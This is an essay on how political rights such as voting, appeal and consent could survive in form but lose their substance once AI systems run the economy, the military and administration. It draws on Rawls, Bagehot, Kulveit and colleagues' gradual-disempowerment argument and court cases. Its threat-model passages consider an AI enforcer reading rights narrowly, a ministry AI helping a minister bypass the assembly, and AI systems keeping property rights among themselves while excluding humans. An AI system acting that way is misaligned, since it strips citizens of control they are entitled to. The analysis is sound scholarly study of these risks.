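# Political rights kept in form but emptied of effect under powerful AI

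## What it means to keep a right in form only

Political rights are the legal means by which people take part in government and protect themselves against it. They include the right to vote, to challenge an official decision in court, and to refuse certain things a government wants to do to a person. A government can break these rights openly by cancelling an election or shutting a court. The rights can also fail while elections take place, courts sit, and officials ask for consent and file the answers, if none of this alters the decisions that people's lives depend on. Political philosophers have long worried about rights that exist mainly on paper, usually with poverty or one-party rule in mind. Powerful AI gives a new reason for this worry, because a society might one day ask AI systems to uphold people's rights when people have little means of insisting on those rights themselves.

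### The charter

The following bill of rights is a fictional illustration. It belongs to a polity of one million adults and has three articles.

1. Every adult may vote for an assembly every four years.
2. Anyone may appeal a public decision to a court.
3. Public authorities must obtain people's consent before making major changes to their lives.

An AI system guarantees all three. It has the power to make officials, companies and other AI systems comply, and it never loses a ballot or a court file. Suppose 700,000 people vote, the count is perfect and the winners take their seats on time. The assembly debates and passes laws. But the polity produces its energy, polices its streets and divides its wealth in exactly the same way whoever wins and whatever they promised.

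Article 1 promises a vote for an assembly, and that vote was held, so it is hard to say who has broken the article, or how. Most people would still think that what the article was meant to secure has been lost. Explaining this precisely takes a few definitions.

### What counts as a hollow right

A *formal right* is a right as the legal text states it, together with its procedure. For Article 1, that means the sentence in the charter plus the register, the ballot, the count and the seating of the winners. The *substance* of a right is the control or protection it is meant to give its holder. Article 1 is meant to give people a share in control over what the polity does, Article 2 protection from wrong decisions, and Article 3 control over the course of their own lives. A *hollow right* is a formal right whose procedure people still follow but which no longer gives its holder the intended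 control or protection.

The word "share" matters because the voters hold control jointly. Article 1 is hollow if all of them together, however they voted, would have no control over the decisions the assembly was supposed to make. The test can't be whether a single voter could have changed the result, because one ballot among 700,000 will almost never decide an election, in this polity or in any healthy democracy. Article 1 can also be partly hollow, since the assembly may lose control of some of those decisions and keep control of others.

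Several other conditions resemble a hollow right, and each calls for a different response. If the authorities cancel the election or strike 100,000 names from the register, they openly violate Article 1. This breaks the formal right itself, so a citizen who goes to court can point to a breach. The holder of a hollow right has no such breach to point to, which is much of why the condition is hard to contest.

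A person can also waive a right. A resident who knows the plans for her street and tells the authorities to stop asking her about them has given up some of her control under Article 3, but she did it herself and could presumably change her mind. People may also leave a right unused. If 600,000 of the million stay home on polling day, the vote keeps its substance as long as they could turn out next time and change what happens. From outside, an unused vote can be hard to tell from a hollow one, because people may well stop voting once they notice that voting no longer matters. Full turnout doesn't show that the vote has substance either, since people can keep voting when it is completely hollow.

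A right that was weak from the beginning has not been hollowed out. If the charter had set up a purely advisory assembly, whose resolutions any official could ignore, voters would have lost nothing when officials ignored them. That might be a bad constitution, and critics should attack it as one. But the distinction is less firm than it looks, because Article 1 does not state what the assembly is for. A defender of the status quo could claim that it was only ever meant to advise, and no one could refute him from the text alone. Calling a right hollow requires an account of its purpose, and people can disagree about purposes in good faith.

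### Rawls on the fair value of political liberties

The American philosopher John Rawls gave an influential account of how an equal right can be worth very little to some who hold it. His theory of justice guarantees every citizen the same basic liberties, including the right to vote and eligibility for office. Radical democrats and socialists had long objected that such liberties may be merely formal, because people with wealth and position can steer legislation in their own favor even when everyone has an equal vote.

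Rawls replied by distinguishing a liberty from its worth. The liberty consists of legal entitlements to do certain things and duties on others not to interfere. Its worth is how useful it is to a particular person. On Rawls's definition, poverty and ignorance reduce the worth but leave the liberty itself unchanged. He admitted that this was only a definition and did not settle any substantive question.

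Rawls accepted unequal worth for most liberties. Richer citizens have more means to use their freedoms, and his theory permits this if the poorest would have even less under a more equal arrangement. He made an exception for the political liberties. Their worth must be approximately equal for all citizens, whatever their social or economic position, so that everyone has a fair opportunity to hold public office and influence political decisions. Rawls called this guarantee the "fair value" of the political liberties.

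Rawls limited this guarantee to the political liberties because he saw the political process as a public facility with limited space, where people with greater means can combine and crowd out the rest. What they win there also shapes the laws everyone else lives under. Guaranteeing the equal worth of religious freedom, for instance, would oblige the state to give extra resources to believers whose faith demands distant pilgrimages or magnificent cathedrals, and he expected this to lead to religious conflict. He did not consider political activity the highest form of life, and he thought most citizens of a large modern state would give it a smaller place than their other freedoms. He offered only a rough guideline for institutions, which was that a society with private property should keep political parties independent of large concentrations of private power and have the public bear much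 of the cost of elections.

The guarantee of fair value for the political liberties has an unsettled place in Rawls's work. Queralt and González-Ricoy find an important difference between his 1971 and 1996 accounts of the basic liberties, since the earlier one protected a formal scheme that included the political liberties. Rawls maintained that fair value was already in the first book and that he had failed to develop it. According to *What is the Argument for the Fair Value of Political Liberty?* (2020), he never clearly stated why people choosing principles of justice would adopt it. Others reject fair value as a goal. *Political Quality* (2009) defends substantive inequalities of political input where they raise the total amount of input, arguing that the demand for equal influence neglects the quality of procedures and of the decisions they produce.

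Fair value comes close to what the charter's voters have lost, but it mainly compares citizens with one another, and citizens can be equal when none of them has any power. Ronald Dworkin's *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution* (1990) distinguishes a horizontal measure of political power, which compares private citizens with one another, from a vertical measure, which compares them with officials. Dworkin remarked that private citizens in totalitarian dictatorships do have equal political power, namely none, and that sham democracies with a single party are usually scrupulous about giving each citizen exactly one vote for that party. The million adults under the charter could be equal in the same way, with no rich faction crowding out the poor but none of them having any political effect.

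Rawls's wording presupposes that there are decisions for citizens to influence, so a generous reading of fair value would cover this case too. Still, it helps to separate how much control citizens have from how it is distributed among them. Even someone who accepts the argument of *Political Quality* has grounds to object here, because unequal influence has not increased citizens' total influence, which is close to zero.

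No representative government could give each citizen as much power over national affairs as a junior member of Congress, let alone a president. If a definition used Dworkin's vertical measure to require equality with officials, every democracy there has ever been would fail it. The definition of a hollow right requires only that the voters together still have the control their right was meant to give them, and it leaves open how much control that was.

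### Royal assent, and when hollowing is a wrong

The British monarch's legal power to refuse assent to a bill has survived in form for three centuries, which makes it a useful test of the definition. A bill becomes law in the United Kingdom when the House of Commons and (except under a special procedure) the House of Lords have approved it and the monarch has given royal assent. The House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007) records that the last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne in 1708, over a bill on the militia in Scotland. The Institute for Government's *The monarch, royal family and parliament* now describes assent as a formality.

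The monarch's right to refuse assent to legislation exists in form only because of a constitutional convention, a rule of political conduct that courts cannot straightforwardly enforce. As Public Law for Everyone's *1,000 words* (2021) explains, this convention covers what monarchs have done since 1708, what they ought to do and what they are likely to do next. None of this appears in the law itself, so someone who read only the legal rule would conclude that the monarch has a veto.

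The journalist Walter Bagehot, writing in the 1860s, had terms for the difference between form and effect. He divided the English constitution into "dignified" parts, which excite and preserve the reverence of the population, and "efficient" parts, by which it works and rules. He counted the monarchy as dignified and the cabinet and the House of Commons as efficient. In *The Monarchy*, a chapter of his book on the constitution, he dismissed the royal veto as a fiction of the past. He wrote that the Queen would have to sign her own death-warrant if both Houses unanimously sent it to her.

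Royal assent therefore looks like a hollow right, or at least a hollow power, because the procedure continues but the monarch no longer controls the outcome. But a power nobody uses may only be dormant. Bagehot noted that the old law books listed a hundred powers of the Queen that "waver between reality and desuetude", and that no lawyer had worked out which of them she could still use. When she tried to create peers for life, the House of Lords told her that this power had lapsed through disuse. Assent is governed by a stronger rule, a convention that the monarch must not refuse, but nobody knows what would happen if a monarch refused today. The refusal of 1708 is also poor evidence of a working veto. The Globalist points out that Parliament by then wanted to undo its own decision on the militia, so Queen Anne was helping it to do so.

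A person who loses control through one procedure may keep some through another. Bagehot reported that courtiers of both George III and Victoria believed the Crown did more than it seemed to. A separate rule, King's Consent, requires the monarch's agreement to bills that may directly affect the monarch's property or interests, generally before Parliament debates them. The Institute for Government also treats this as a formality, though critics have objected to the Crown being consulted on the content of coming bills. So calling a particular right or power "hollow" doesn't imply that its holder has no influence at all.

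If royal assent is hollow, few people regard that as an injustice. The monarch's legal title is valid, so a legal title cannot be enough to make hollowing a wrong. The monarch has no sound claim to the control behind the title. Public Law for Everyone observes that it would be fundamentally undemocratic for a hereditary ruler to block a law that the legislature had adopted. Monarchs also come to the throne knowing that convention requires them to assent, so nobody has tricked them into thinking that their signature decides anything.

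Hollowing wrongs people when they lose control that they are entitled to and have not knowingly given up. The voters under the charter meet both conditions. They have to live under the polity's decisions, which is a strong reason for them to have a say, and nobody asked them to give it up. They would not have been wronged if they had agreed, after open debate, to let a central bank set interest rates. But they would have a grievance if the assembly had gradually lost that power over twenty years while the ballot papers stayed the same, even if no one had planned it.

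This test is not neutral, because it depends on a view about who ought to rule. A convinced royalist would deny that the monarch's claim is a bad one, and no definition of "hollow" will settle that disagreement. The second condition can also be hard to apply, since parents may knowingly give up control that their children, too young to vote on the matter, never agreed to lose.

Bagehot thought the monarchy was most useful as a "disguise" that let the country's real rulers change without "heedless people" noticing. He approved of this because he considered most of the English unfit for elective government, and believed they would almost tremble to learn how close to it they already were. Public Law for Everyone describes the convention on assent more mildly, as a kind of constitutional "doublethink" that lets people say both that the monarch has meaningful powers and that the country is a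 democracy. The disguise in Bagehot's England hid a shift of power towards elected politicians, but in the charter's polity an election could itself become the dignified part and hide the voters' own loss of power. Voters who mistook a ceremonial assembly for a governing one would not have given up that power knowingly.

### The enforcer and the counterweight

The AI system that guarantees the charter is an *enforcer*, meaning one or more AI systems with the task and the power to make others respect people's rights. It would count the votes, make sure that defeated politicians left office, carry out court orders against an unwilling ministry and stop a resettlement that the residents had not agreed to. Police, judges, election officials and soldiers share this work today. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers how AI could automate much of policing and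 the military, and could come to interpret laws and even make judicial decisions. The idea of an enforcer also assumes that somebody gives such systems a bill of rights and enough power to uphold it.

How the enforcer understands those rights would matter less if people had another way to defend them. They have usually had a *counterweight*, which is something they can do or withhold that hurts whoever ignores their rights. They can revolt, for example, or withhold work, taxes or military service. Kulveit and colleagues describe how states have historically relied on their citizens for labour, revenue and soldiers. Even totalitarian rulers have needed people to staff their security forces, and those people can refuse orders. With a counterweight, voters whose ballots no longer had any effect could go on strike, and the official interpreter of Article 1 would not be the only one with a say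 in what it promises.

In a society where AI systems do the work, fund the state and guard it, people no longer have a counterweight, and their protection depends almost entirely on how the enforcer reads the charter. If the enforcer understood Article 1 as a promise only that elections will take place, it would make sure they took place, possibly for centuries, and nobody would have the leverage to make it reconsider. The argument about gradual disempowerment holds that people without a counterweight would lose the substance of their rights. Whether they would is a separate question, which depends on what has made governments respect those rights so far.

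## Why people without leverage could be left with rights in form only

The argument that people without a counterweight would keep their formal rights and lose the substance has four steps.

1. Rights have held largely because their holders could make violations costly.
2. Advanced AI removes the state's need for human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
3. Abolishing a right openly costs more than leaving it in place without effect.
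4. So hollow rights are a likelier result than abolished ones.

### How citizens make violations costly

A government commands the police and the treasury, so it is not obvious why a list of rights should restrain it. James Madison, a principal drafter of the US Constitution, feared that its limits on power would be mere "parchment barriers". A court set up to enforce the list faces the same problem, because officials who can ignore a right can presumably also ignore the judges who uphold it. Levinson (2011), writing in the *Harvard Law Review*, asked why institutions that bind a government to its commitments should be any more stable than the commitments themselves.

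*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to examine how citizens help keep a democracy stable. In Weingast's account, a democracy is stable only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect the limits it sets on them. Citizens have to coordinate to police those limits, but their interests differ, which makes it hard for them to agree on a common response without some guide.

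Suppose the government in the charter's polity removes 300,000 northerners from the electoral register, and only a strike by 600,000 people would force it to back down. The northerners can't do this alone. The southerners have lost nothing yet and would lose wages by striking, so they will join only if they expect enough others to join and fear that they could be next. The government can also buy some of them off with what it takes from the north. But if everyone treats any breach of Article 1 as the signal to strike, and the government foresees this, it will leave the register alone. No strike will then take place, so the article will seem to enforce itself.

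On this view, the text matters because people can use it to judge when to act together. Hadfield and Weingast, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe a legal order in which ordinary citizens punish violators by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. To do this, citizens need a shared standard of what deserves punishment. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to the administrators a government asks to carry out a violation. If everyone knows the law, and knows that everyone else knows it, each administrator can better predict what the others will do when the order comes.

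Some comparative evidence supports this account. In a 2018 interview with the University of Virginia, law professor Mila Versteeg described research she conducted with Adam Chilton. They found that rights people exercise through organizations, such as freedom of religion and the right to form unions or parties, are particularly hard to violate because the organizations have both the motive and the means to resist. In Russia, small religious groups held off comprehensive restrictions until 2016, whereas free speech declined almost immediately. The ban on torture is not tied to any particular group, and only 12.3 percent of countries with such a ban in their constitutions fully upheld it. The figures were 22.9 percent for fair trials and 26.7 percent for freedom of expression.

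The percentages alone are weak evidence about leverage, because "fully" is a strict standard and governments can hide torture more easily than they can hide the closing of a church. The contrast between organized and unorganized rights is better evidence that leverage has been one important reason governments respect rights, though there may be others, such as officials' own belief that torture is wrong.

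### How an elite can offset a wider franchise

A small group with more leverage than voters can also use it against them. Economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson model this in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008). They distinguish *de jure* power, which political institutions allocate, from *de facto* power, which groups have through wealth, weapons or the ability to organize. Extending the vote changes de jure power, but an elite may respond by investing in de facto power, for instance by bribing politicians, capturing parties or paying for paramilitaries.

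In the model, an elite and a much larger body of citizens compete for power in every period. The winners choose between a competitive labor market and one that holds wages down for the elite's benefit. The elite's power is its total spending on politics multiplied by φ, the effectiveness of each unit spent. The citizens' power has a random part, ω, because it is hard to predict when so many people will manage to organize. In a democracy, citizens also get a fixed advantage, η, from their de jure power.

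The citizens could spend money on politics too, but in the model they don't, since each of them has too little at stake. Suppose that 1,000 owners face a million workers and that low wages simply transfer money from one group to the other. Each owner then gains a thousand times what each worker loses. So only the owners invest, and their chance of winning is

- without democracy: F(φMx)
- with democracy: F(φMy − η)

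Here M is the number of people in the elite, x and y are what each of them spends under the two regimes, and F gives the probability that the citizens' random strength falls below the number in brackets. Each member of the elite goes on spending until one more unit costs as much as it adds in expected gain. What they gain by winning is the same under both regimes. If their money is also equally effective under both, they stop at the same chance of winning, which requires

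y = x + η/(φM)

For example, if there are 1,000 owners, φ is 1 and each owner spends 2 units when workers have no vote, the elite has 2,000 units of power. Suffrage then gives the workers a democratic advantage worth 500 units of power, and each owner responds by spending 2.5 units. The elite's power rises to 2,500, but the vote cancels 500 of it, so the workers still win sometimes, but only as often as they did without the vote.

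Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance, and it depends on the assumption that political spending is equally effective in both regimes. If spending is less effective in a democracy, the elite offsets only part of the voters' advantage. A large enough advantage can lead the elite to stop spending altogether, after which democracy becomes permanent. But a smaller increase in the voters' advantage may backfire, because the elite then has more to lose from future democracy and spends more to prevent it. The same conditions can sometimes support either a secure democracy or an elite that fully offsets the voters' advantage, so the outcome may depend on what people expect.

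In the basic version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, an elite that wins also abolishes democracy for the next period. Elections survive alongside policies that favor the elite, an outcome they call "captured democracy", only when they also assume that political institutions are harder to change than economic ones. This outcome is close to a hollow Article 1. The model therefore shows how voters could keep the vote and lose control of policy, but it assumes that elections are hard to abolish.

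Acemoglu and Robinson's main historical example is the US South after the Civil War. Former slaves gained freedom and the vote, yet the region largely kept its system of plantations and low-wage, uneducated labor, and it stayed relatively poor until the middle of the twentieth century. Landowners and their allies preserved this system through restrictions on workers' movement, disenfranchisement, intimidation and lynching. Several of these openly attacked the formal right to vote, so the South is a clearer example of de facto power defeating a legal reform than of a right that remains in law but has no effect. A wider franchise does not always fail, however. Acemoglu and Robinson note that democratization in Britain brought important changes in policy, and that studies comparing many countries disagree about how much political institutions matter.

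AI would have two opposite effects on the contest between the elite and citizens. The elite in the model wants cheap labor, but owners whose machines did all the work would gain nothing from low wages, so they would invest less in repression. Citizens would presumably still disagree with these owners about other things, such as who gets the land and how heavily to tax AI profits, but they could no longer use strikes to exert pressure. The model cannot be used to determine which effect is larger because it does not include machines that replace workers.

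### What the state would stop needing from people

Kulveit and colleagues make the most detailed case for the forecast that people would lose their leverage over the state. They examine how the state's dependence on its citizens would change in three areas.

A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has reason to keep them educated and productive. Historically, this need, along with the need for motivated soldiers, encouraged states to fund schools and extend political rights. If AI systems produced most of the economy's output, they would also generate most of the government's revenue. If taxes on people's work fell from 80 percent of a government's income to 2 percent, a tax strike that could once have emptied the treasury would have little effect on its budget.

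Kulveit and colleagues compare this with *rentier states*, which live mainly on external income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay no taxes tend to engage less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the loyalty of the army and the social elite. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because an oil state still needs people to staff its ministries and army. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore do less damage where strong institutions already exist, although people have always run those institutions too.

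Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and if a government badly harms the families and communities they come from, they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Automated forces would weaken both checks, and AI surveillance might let a government predict unrest and stop it before a protest puts pressure on anyone. In Dragu and Polborn's account, each administrator is unsure whether the others will obey, but that uncertainty would not exist in a ministry of AI systems that all follow instructions.

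The legal system would change more subtly. Today human officials interpret the law and have some discretion in applying it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make legislation so complex that people struggle to deal with the law directly, and that politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. People would still be sovereign in name and vote for what they wanted, but the important decisions would become disconnected from citizens and even from politicians.

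A government could try to prevent this by reserving certain posts for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong pressure against doing so, because rival states would gain an advantage from automating, AI administration would be cheaper and more consistent, and rulers would like officials who build no independent power base. These pressures are reasons to expect more automation, but they don't show that it will be complete. Even under partial automation, rights could lose their effect if the state could do without so many people that those who remained could no longer stop it. A small staff of engineers or commanders might still have great leverage, but they might not use it for anyone else.

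### Why rulers keep rights they do not respect

Governments have long promised rights that they had no intention of honoring. David Law and Mila Versteeg measured how far countries fell short in their study "Sham Constitutions" (2013). As Law explained in *Uganda at 50 and the problem of "sham constitutions"* (2012), they compared promises with practice across personal integrity rights, civil and political freedoms, and socioeconomic and group rights. Countries that promised a wide range of rights and failed to uphold them scored lowest. Sudan ranked worst, followed closely by Zimbabwe. A law lecturer in Uganda had just called its constitution "an elaborate farce", but the country was not among the worst twenty-five.

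The scores measure the gap between text and practice, so a government that promises little can't score very badly, however brutal it is. Sham constitutions in this sense also include more than hollow rights, because they cover outright violations of formal rights, such as police torturing people when the constitution bans torture. The study therefore shows that bad governments often leave rights in the text, but not that they usually follow the procedure and remove its effect.

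Law and Versteeg (2014), in *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism*, suggest that a dictator might promise rights in a constitution because countries that openly reject human rights and democracy risk ostracism by other countries, while no effective mechanism forces an authoritarian state to keep its promises. In *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (2025), Chilton and Versteeg argue that adding more rights to a constitution can even help a government break some of them, by giving it excuses to ignore the ones it dislikes. They tested this with a survey experiment during a constitutional referendum in Chile, a case study, and data on many countries from 1946 to 2018.

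Comparing countries would not have been enough to show how constitutional rights affect practice. *Three trends in constitutional rights protection* points out that young states tend to have many rights in their constitutions and poor records of respecting them, while some old democracies have fewer rights and good records. Adding rights might therefore improve practice even though countries with more of them behave worse on average.

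Recent authoritarian governments come closer to deliberately emptying rights of their effect. *On New Autocrats, Imitation and Flattery* (2021) discusses Rosalind Dixon and David Landau's book *Abusive Constitutional Borrowing* and describes rulers who have their lawyers imitate liberal constitutions to subvert them, where earlier rulers might have staged a coup. In the University of Virginia interview, Versteeg gave the example of leaders in Russia and Mexico who bought broadcasters' airtime, or whole news stations, instead of banning criticism, so people could still speak freely but fewer would hear them.

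Weingast's account helps explain the appeal of such methods. When a government cancels an election, everyone sees the same violation on the same day and can treat it as the signal to resist. If the assembly gradually loses control over energy policy, people may disagree for years about whether anything has happened. So a government that fears coordinated resistance has good reason to keep the election.

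The problem with the argument is that it assumes most of this resistance is gone. If AI has made strikes and revolts harmless, a government can cancel the election without fearing them, so it has much less reason to keep up appearances. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect a state that needs little from average citizens to face weaker consequences for rolling back civil liberties.

Law and Versteeg's work on dictatorships supports the same conclusion. Some authoritarian constitutions openly limit rights. The Saudi constitution, for example, requires the media to use courteous language and conform to state regulation. Law and Versteeg expected monarchies and military regimes to be more open about such limits than civilian dictatorships, because monarchs have more historical legitimacy and soldiers have more capacity for coercion. The evidence supported this. A government with an automated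 army would have even more capacity for coercion than a junta, so it might openly say that the people no longer rule.

Rights could survive in form partly because people would probably lose their leverage over years. During those years, a government that wanted more freedom of action would do better to weaken the vote than to abolish it. Once it could safely abolish the vote, it would gain little by doing so, since powerless elections cost little to run and don't bother anyone with power. Other states might also still object to abolition, and officials or owners within the ruling group might rely on the old constitution to settle disputes among themselves.

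An enforcer could again make rights hard to abolish. If it guaranteed an assembly election every four years, a government that wanted to escape the voters could not cancel the election, but it might be free to have the assembly's decisions made elsewhere. So rights seem more likely to be hollowed out than abolished where people lose power gradually, or where something still protects the text. If a small group seized power suddenly with an AI army and no enforcer stopped it, open abolition would be at least as likely.

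### Pensioners, property and aligned AI

Many people have secure rights today even though they could not hurt the state by withholding anything. Pensioners no longer work or serve in the army, and a severely disabled person may never have done either. This is an objection to the claim that people have kept their rights because they could hurt a state that violated them.

Pensioners and people with severe disabilities can keep their rights even when they have little leverage of their own. Pensioners have working relatives, and younger voters expect to be old one day, so a government that took away the rights of everyone over seventy would face resistance from people with leverage. Pensioners would lose this protection if nobody had leverage. The protection of people with severe disabilities is harder to explain by self-interest, since many citizens protect them because they care about them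 or think it right. These cases show that rights don't rest on leverage alone, and that the leverage protecting a person's rights can belong to someone else. They don't show that concern for others would be enough in a society where those who cared had no power.

A related objection is that law and property could protect people whose work is no longer needed. Retirees can live comfortably on savings and investments without working, and humanity as a whole might do the same by owning land and companies in an economy that AI systems run. The law also already protects the weak from the strong. Every individual is far weaker than the rest of society combined, yet most people don't expect the rest of society to rob them. This objection challenges both the claim that leverage explains why rights hold and the claim that AI would take people's leverage away, since owners could still withhold their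 capital.

The rest of society, however, is made up of people who each need the law to protect them from everyone else. AI systems might likewise want secure property rights among themselves without extending them to humans. Colonial settlers often kept strict property law among themselves while taking land from the people who already lived there.

People's share of wealth might also shrink even under fair rules. If people and AI systems each started with half of all wealth, and people's wealth grew by 3 percent a year while the AI systems' grew by 8 percent, people would hold about 9 percent after fifty years. People could avoid this by having AI systems invest for them at the same rate of return, but their leverage would then depend on those systems following their instructions.

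The retirement argument is strongest as a claim about living standards. People could be richer than ever with a small share of a very large economy, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that capital ownership or public payments might let them benefit from its growth. But people could be rich and still have votes that affect nothing. Some would reply that this is no great loss, because many aristocrats went on living well after they lost power during industrialization. Those who say this accept that people would lose control and dispute only how much it matters.

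The most promising objection is that aligned AI could supply the missing leverage. An AI system is *aligned*, roughly, if it does what people want of it. Systems that aimed to protect people's rights, and had the power to stop officials from violating them, could deter violations even if no one went on strike. Then, even if the forecast about human labor is right, people could lose their own leverage without their rights losing substance.

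Alignment protects political rights if AI systems are aligned with the right people about the right thing. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent disempowerment. A ministry's AI could be perfectly aligned with the minister and help him bypass the assembly. An AI enforcer aligned with the citizens would do better, if anyone could trust it with so much power, but it would still have to interpret Article 1 as promising more than elections.

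## When decisions move away from the elected body

*Relocation* means that voters still elect the same body, but it no longer decides what it used to decide, or what people would expect such a body to decide. Under Article 1 of the charter, 700,000 people would still elect the assembly, but someone else would decide how the polity produced its energy.

Voters' rights can keep their substance when decisions move away from the elected body. An assembly that puts an energy authority in charge of the grid keeps control if it can dismiss the authority's head, overrule her or take the power back. Parliaments delegate constantly and couldn't govern otherwise. But the assembly must be able to use these powers in practice, which requires people who understand the grid as well as legal authority. Article 1 loses substance when voters want a different energy policy and the assembly can no longer deliver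 it.

### Four ways out of the assembly

Decisions move most visibly when the assembly formally transfers its powers. It might pass an energy act that gives an AI system the authority to set output and prices. Anyone can read the act and see which powers moved and when, so opponents know what to challenge.

A shift in who decides is much harder to see when the assembly keeps its legal power but always follows advice. Suppose the assembly has approved all 400 energy plans that an AI system recommended. The record alone doesn't prove that the AI system decides, since members who checked every plan and found it good would have the same record. The answer depends on why they agree. If they can't assess the plans, or if nobody else could write a plan that would keep the electricity on, their vote has become largely a formality, much like royal assent.

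Decisions can also move away from the elected body through the discretion used in carrying out its laws. An act that requires "reliable and affordable" energy doesn't specify which districts lose power first in a shortage. Human officials fill such gaps too, but an AI system might make ten million of these choices a year, all of them lawful, and together they could determine most of how energy policy affects people. A new majority might then pass a new act with little effect, because the system kept interpreting "reliable" as it had before.

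Some decisions never reach the assembly because they are new. The polity might come to depend on computing power, which someone has to divide among medical research, companies, the police and the AI systems that run public services. The charter's drafters did not foresee this, so the owners of the machines decide. The assembly keeps all its formal powers, but they now cover a smaller share of the decisions that matter.

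Controlling which questions reach the ballot differs from all four, because it limits what voters can choose even when the assembly keeps its powers. Courts had to decide who was really making a decision long before anyone proposed an AI legislator, and their answers have varied widely.

### Road money in Alabama

The US Voting Rights Act of 1965 was meant to stop the exclusion of Black voters, mainly in the South. Its section 5 required certain states and counties to get approval, known as *preclearance*, from the Attorney General or a federal court before changing any "standard, practice, or procedure with respect to voting". In *Presley v. Etowah County Commission* (1992), the Supreme Court had to decide whether section 5 covered a change in elected officials' powers.

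The county commissioners in Etowah County, Alabama, mainly looked after roads. Four of them each ran a road district, with its own workshop, crew and equipment, and decided how to spend that district's share of the road money. A court settlement in 1986 added two seats and had each commissioner elected by a separate district. The new seats went to Presley, who was Black, and Williams, who was white.

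In August 1987 the four remaining commissioners outvoted the two newcomers and kept all the road workshops for themselves. They put Presley in charge of maintaining the courthouse. The same day, the commission stopped dividing road money among districts and put it in a common fund controlled by the whole commission, where the four had a majority. The lower court had found that the resolution on the workshops needed preclearance, so the Supreme Court considered only the common fund and a change in Russell County. In 1979, after a commissioner was indicted for corruption, Russell County had moved control over roads from individual commissioners to an appointed engineer. Seven years later, its voters elected their first two Black commissioners of modern times.

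The Court held, by six votes to three, that neither change concerned voting. Justice Kennedy wrote that section 5 covered how people vote, who may vote, who may stand and which offices voters fill. People in both counties still elected the same commissioners. He argued that if weakening an official counted as a change in voting, so would cutting her budget, and every county would need federal approval for every new budget. He accepted that in a real sense "every decision taken by government implicates voting", which was why he wanted a firm boundary. The Court left open whether a change could go so far that it in effect replaced an elected office with an appointed one. Russell County had not gone that far, because its commission still appointed the engineer and set his budget.

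Justice Stevens, writing for the three dissenters, thought the history of the two counties was a better guide than any hypothetical about budgets. The Act defined voting to include "all action necessary to make a vote effective", and Congress had expected white majorities to invent new ways of keeping power as more Black citizens registered. For Etowah County, he proposed a narrow rule requiring preclearance for any reallocation of an elected office's power that followed both a Black candidate's victory and a court settlement meant to give Black voters representation. In response to the worry about workload, he noted that the Attorney General had handled more than 17,000 requests that fiscal year and approved over 99 percent of them, and that the Department of Justice had been reviewing transfers of power for years without paralyzing government.

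Stevens makes the stronger argument about Etowah County, where the timing and the pair of resolutions leave little doubt about what the four commissioners were doing. But his reasoning would not help the charter's voters. He was looking for a majority that took power from a minority, and the lower court had likewise counted only transfers between officials who answered to different groups of voters. If the whole electorate loses control of energy policy, no group of voters has lost power to another.

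Congress renewed section 5's preclearance requirement in 2006, but *Riley v. Kennedy* (2008), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, cited doubts about whether the renewed section was constitutional. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, so section 5 remained law but applied almost nowhere.

### The Lisbon judgment

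Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a much broader view of the right to vote in its judgment of 30 June 2009 on the Treaty of Lisbon, which gave the European Union new powers and changed how it worked. Several citizens, many of them members of parliament, complained that the treaty would leave too little for the German parliament, the Bundestag, to decide. They relied on Article 38 of the German constitution, which guarantees the right to elect the Bundestag, although the treaty did not change Bundestag elections.

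The Court let them argue this. It held that the right to vote includes a right to democratic self-determination, and that a reorganization of the state can violate the right to vote if the people's will can no longer effectively shape public authority. This can happen through a "loss of substance" in the Bundestag's freedom to act. Wohlfahrt (2009) lists the three questions the judges addressed, all of which started from an alleged violation of the right to vote. One was whether the Bundestag kept sufficiently weighty powers of its own.

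The Court said that European integration must leave member states enough room to shape economic, cultural and social living conditions. It considered some areas especially sensitive: criminal law, the use of force by police and army, basic decisions on taxing and spending, social policy, and matters of cultural importance such as family law, schools and relations with religious communities. Any powers transferred had to be reasonably precise and in principle revocable, and Germany could not grant a "blanket empowerment" or let the Union decide how far its own powers went. The Court reasoned that voters hold the Bundestag responsible for a transfer, and that the Bundestag can't answer for powers whose extent nobody knew when it gave them away.

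Despite these strong principles, the Court upheld the act approving the treaty. It objected only to a companion law, because it gave the two chambers of parliament too small a part in later European decisions. Germany had to fix that law before it could complete ratification. The remedy for a possible loss of power was more participation by parliament, which helps only if parliament uses it to make decisions.

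Kennedy would have asked how much loss is too much, and the German judges had no formula for deciding. Their list of sensitive areas is also disputable because it largely follows what nation states have traditionally done. Still, the judgment shows that a court can read a bare right to vote as protecting the elected body's power to decide. Such a court could hear a complaint from the charter's voters that would have failed under *Presley*.

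### A credit score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that uses personal data to calculate how likely people are to repay their debts. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, the case began when a consumer whose credit application had failed because of their score asked for information about the logic behind the score and for the erasure of data. Much of the case depended on Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, which allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only under certain conditions, such as that person's consent.

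SCHUFA argued that it made no decision because it only supplied a score, and the lender decided independently about the loan, as the National Law Review recounts. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person.

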